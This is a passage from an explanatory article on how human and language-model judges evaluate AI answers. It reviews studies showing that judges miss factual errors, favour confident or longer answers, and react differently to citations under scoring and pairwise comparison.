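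Three people without expert knowledge compared the answers. They chose the sounder answer in about 63% of judgments and the one with planted errors in about 19%, and declared a tie in 18%. Excluding ties, they chose the sounder answer 76.8% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the 76.8% has a margin of error of five to eight percentage points, depending on how independent the three people's verdicts on the same pair were.

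Judges might do worse in an ordinary evaluation. Here the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so the answers were similar in style and quality, and little besides the facts could sway the judges. Answers from two different systems also differ in tone, length and layout. Specialists with sources and plenty of time, however, would probably do better than these three judges.

These mistakes pull a preference ratio toward 50%. Suppose system B is more accurate than system A on a share p of questions, and judges pick the more accurate answer with probability q, whichever system wrote it. Leaving ties aside:

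B's preference ratio = 1/2 + (2q − 1) × (p − 1/2)

If B is more accurate on 70% of questions and judges prefer the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time (q = 0.768), B's preference ratio is 61%. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting B's lead would take about 66 decisive judgments from perfect judges and about 229 from these judges.

Mistakes like these cost money but don't change which system wins, whereas biased mistakes can. Suppose A and B are each more accurate on half the questions, but B sounds more confident. Judges pick the right answer 90% of the time when B is more accurate and 60% of the time when A is. They are right 75% of the time overall, about as often as the people in the experiment, but B's preference ratio is 65% instead of 50%. Collecting more judgments would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

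### Model judges with and without a fact-checker

Findeis and colleagues gave the same pairs to language models. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with two different prompts:

| Prompt | Without fact-checking | With fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Short ("select the better" text) | 63% | 81% |
| Detailed, asking the model to write its own answer first | 78% | 80% |

The fact-checker is a version of SAFE, and the model sees its results before picking an answer. Adding it to the short prompt helped a lot, but switching to the detailed prompt helped almost as much without any searching. Adding the fact-checker to the detailed prompt gained two points, or about two pairs out of 100, which could easily be chance.

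When the researchers let GPT-4o use a search tool but did not guide it through the steps, it did no better than without search, and with the detailed prompt it often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

The best of these model judges scored a little higher than people did. People's score of 76.8% excludes the pairs they called ties, which were probably the hardest, while the models were supposed to choose every time. With half credit for ties, people scored about 72%.

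A consistent judge can still prefer the wrong answer most of the time, as a test on computer code shows. Findeis and colleagues paired correct solutions to programming problems with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, the model judges preferred the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that models may favor text that resembles their own. When judges given a detailed prompt could also run the code, their rate rose from 38% to 72%.

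### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, report that "preference scores" give too little weight to factual accuracy. Their crowd workers saw two answers at a time but did not choose between them. They rated each answer from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), using whatever criteria they thought important. The finding is therefore evidence against Likert scores for overall quality, and it applies to preference ratios only if people choose between answers in the same way as they rate them.

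The answers were 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group of workers marked whether each one contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The workers who gave overall scores may not have minded factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. A second experiment suggests that many people don't notice. Hosking and colleagues secretly told the models to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive way. Workers then marked each answer for factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group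 found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. If one system were more assertive and made more errors than another, workers asked which was more factually accurate would pick the wrong one.

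The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have biased them, but the bias would have to be very large to explain why workers found less than a tenth as many errors in assertive answers as the researchers did.

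The workers in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a score of 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa but less sensitive to nearly all the verdicts being the same. That is higher than most of the kappas for correctness in Su and colleagues' study, whose judges looked up every statement. Hosking and colleagues' workers may have agreed partly because they overlooked the same errors.

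Other faults also influenced the workers' verdicts on facts, even when the question was about accuracy alone. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different request. Workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked these answers as less factual.

Workers who had just checked an answer for errors gave it overall scores that correlated more closely with those errors than the scores from people who had not checked. This supports having judges check each answer before they give a verdict, as WebGPT's contractors did in some of their comparisons.

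Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, although Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive because they are good.

### Citations that support nothing

The best evidence about style and human choices comes from websites where people vote between two answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on language models that search the web. Users asked their own questions, saw answers from two anonymous models and voted for the one they preferred. They could also call a tie or say both were bad.

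The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley–Terry model to see which were associated with winning. For about 800 conversations, another language model read the cited pages and labeled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with one more unit of either type, as the researchers scaled the counts, would win about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

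Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. But a claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant, so this doesn't mean that they rewarded false claims. The votes also show only a correlation. An answer that contains more information has room for more citations of both kinds, and users also preferred longer answers.

Miroyan and colleagues also compared the models' win rates with their accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 66.7% of its contests and GPT-4o mini won 29.3%, but their accuracy with web search was almost the same (90.6% and 91.2%). Counting only votes on questions that asked for facts or a summary of facts hardly changed the win rates (68.3% and 30.3%). For these two models, the win rates were therefore a poor guide to accuracy on short questions. SimpleQA doesn't measure errors in long answers, however,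 and all ten models scored between 89% and 93% on it.

This does not mean the votes were careless. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues say they do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one, because only the user knows what the question was for.

### Researchers who vote on answers about research

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, ran a similar site for questions about scientific literature and got a different result:

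| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 11,650 users, anyone who agreed to the terms | Mainly 102 researchers with an hour's training |
| Where the sources came from | Each system's own search | The same 30 excerpts for both systems |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
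| Length of the answer | +0.334 | +0.141 |

The researchers voted for answers with supporting citations and against answers with irrelevant or contradicting citations. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, so they were more likely than the average user to know what a cited paper said or to check.

But the sites differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. On Search Arena, a model that gave many citations may have searched more thoroughly and found more useful information, so users could have preferred its answers for the information rather than the citations. On SciArena, both models worked from the same excerpts, which removes most of that advantage. Zhao and colleagues also removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting. And because they counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, some of the penalty may come from the contradicting ones.

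There is also strong evidence that the researchers' votes were reliable. A second expert from the same area gave the same verdict 82% of the time, and people who voted again on the same pair at least two weeks later repeated their verdict 94% of the time. The penalty for bad citations is some evidence that the votes were valid too, though it concerns whether sources support the answers rather than whether the answers are true.

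Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety by how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources:

variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2, and citing each paper twice doubles the number of citations without changing the variety.

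Judges preferred answers with more varied citations but fewer of them. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with a win rate 1.8 percentage points higher, and the same increase in the number of citations with one 3.5 points lower. In a separate set of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with PhD-level training, the figures were 11.7 points higher and 6.5 points lower. Those annotators also penalized mismatches between citations and reference lists by 10.1 points.

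The SciArena team, using largely the same votes, had found that more citations helped slightly. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant, along with length, content and the model that wrote the answer. A simple citation count partly reflects how many different sources an answer cites. When variety is held constant, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources, which makes a text harder to read. A strong model may also cite more and win for other reasons.

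This doesn't settle whether people reward irrelevant citations, because Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims. Repeated citations can be a good sign if the writer is attributing each claim to the one paper that supports it. A team that used these preferences to improve its system might teach it to cite less often, which would make its errors harder to find.

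### When scores and choices contradict each other

The studies of citations used only choices, and Hosking's used only ratings. Bansal and colleagues collected both for the same answers. The 58% disagreement that they report for people seems to be a slip, since their table gives 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is the breakdown for people:

| | Share of 500 comparisons |
|---|---|
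| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Scores tied, but people chose a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores differed, but people called a tie | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the differences involved a tie under one method. Reversals were less common, but they made up about a third of the cases in which both methods produced a winner. The two methods would agree by chance in about 33% of comparisons, so kappa is only about 0.11.

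Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the inconsistency between scores and choices, since people also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices. The two comparisons are not quite equivalent, because combining several people's judgments removes some noise.

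It is also unclear whether choosing between answers or scoring them puts more weight on accuracy. According to the paper's abstract, people gave higher scores to denser answers but preferred accuracy when choosing. But in the main text's example, people chose the denser answer because the other one was dull, while those giving scores marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. A few conflicting examples are not enough to conclude that choices favor accuracy more than scores do.

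The judging method affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of a language model, one using scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other using its choices between answers. When people compared answers directly, the choice-based version improved on the original by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based version by 5.3. When people scored the answers, the choice-based version improved by 4.3 points and the score-based version by 5.0. Neither set of figures shows which version made fewer factual errors.

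### Answers that mislead model judges

There is stronger evidence that comparing can be worse than scoring, but it comes from language models acting as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added "distractor features" to answers, which the judge favors but which don't make an answer better. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared answers and in 9% when they gave absolute scores.

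Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the answers. They used one set of ordinary answers and one set of pairs in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with the human verdict:

| Judge | Ordinary answers: scoring | Ordinary answers: comparing | Misleading answers: scoring | Misleading answers: comparing |
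|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing worked better for ordinary answers with four of the five models tested, but worse for misleading answers with all five. That disadvantage shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o, and today's models are much stronger than either.

Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the model had correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer before choosing it anyway. Having the model assess each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's result on misleading answers from 36.1% to 54.2%, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

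People may have a similar weakness. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complicated decisions by considering only some of the information. But scoring a long answer is complicated too, so these studies don't show that comparing answers is worse than scoring them.

The 35% and 9% may not apply to people, because the distractors were features that model judges favor, and people have different tastes. In Hou and colleagues' analysis of SciArena, three of the four model judges preferred longer answers, while people showed no reliable preference. In the smaller set of comparisons, people penalized citations that didn't match the reference list, but the models did not.

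A model can also score each answer without seeing the other. People remember the answers they have just read, and researchers often show them two or more at once even when asking for scores, as Su and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues did. People's scores are already partly comparisons, so the two methods should differ less for people than for models. Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in the more confident answer of each pair, then having some people score the answers separately and others choose between them.

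### What each method lets through

If judges favor system B because it sounds confident, the bias affects both score differences and direct comparisons, but its apparent size depends on the method. Suppose two systems are equally accurate, but judges perceive B's answers as 0.2 points better than they are. B's average score is then 0.2 points higher however noisy the judges are, while its preference ratio depends on the noise. If the noise in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.15 points, as estimated for the judges of news summaries, B wins 57% of comparisons. If the judges are much more consistent and the standard deviation is 0.3 points, B wins 75%. Making judges more consistent therefore makes the same small bias look larger in a preference ratio. This might also partly explain why distractors flipped so many of the model judges' choices.

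The table shows which problems affect which method when people are the judges:

| Problem | Scores | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Judges miss factual errors | Yes | Yes |
| Confident wording hides errors | Yes, when judges mark each answer for errors | Probably, but untested |
| Longer answers seem better | Yes, until they become repetitive | Yes in Search Arena, less so among researchers |
| Irrelevant citations impress judges | Untested | Yes for the general public, no for researchers |
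| Some judges are harsher than others | Yes, unless each judge scores both systems | No |
| Some judges call more ties than others | No, unless researchers derive preferences from the scores | Yes |
| A small bias decides most close cases | No, the average shows how small it is | Yes |

The problems that affect only one method come mostly from how people use a scale or a tie option, and researchers can correct for them with better design or statistics. Missed errors and the effect of confident wording are harder to deal with because they can't be detected from the scores or choices alone. Hosking and colleagues discovered how much their workers had missed only by checking the facts themselves.
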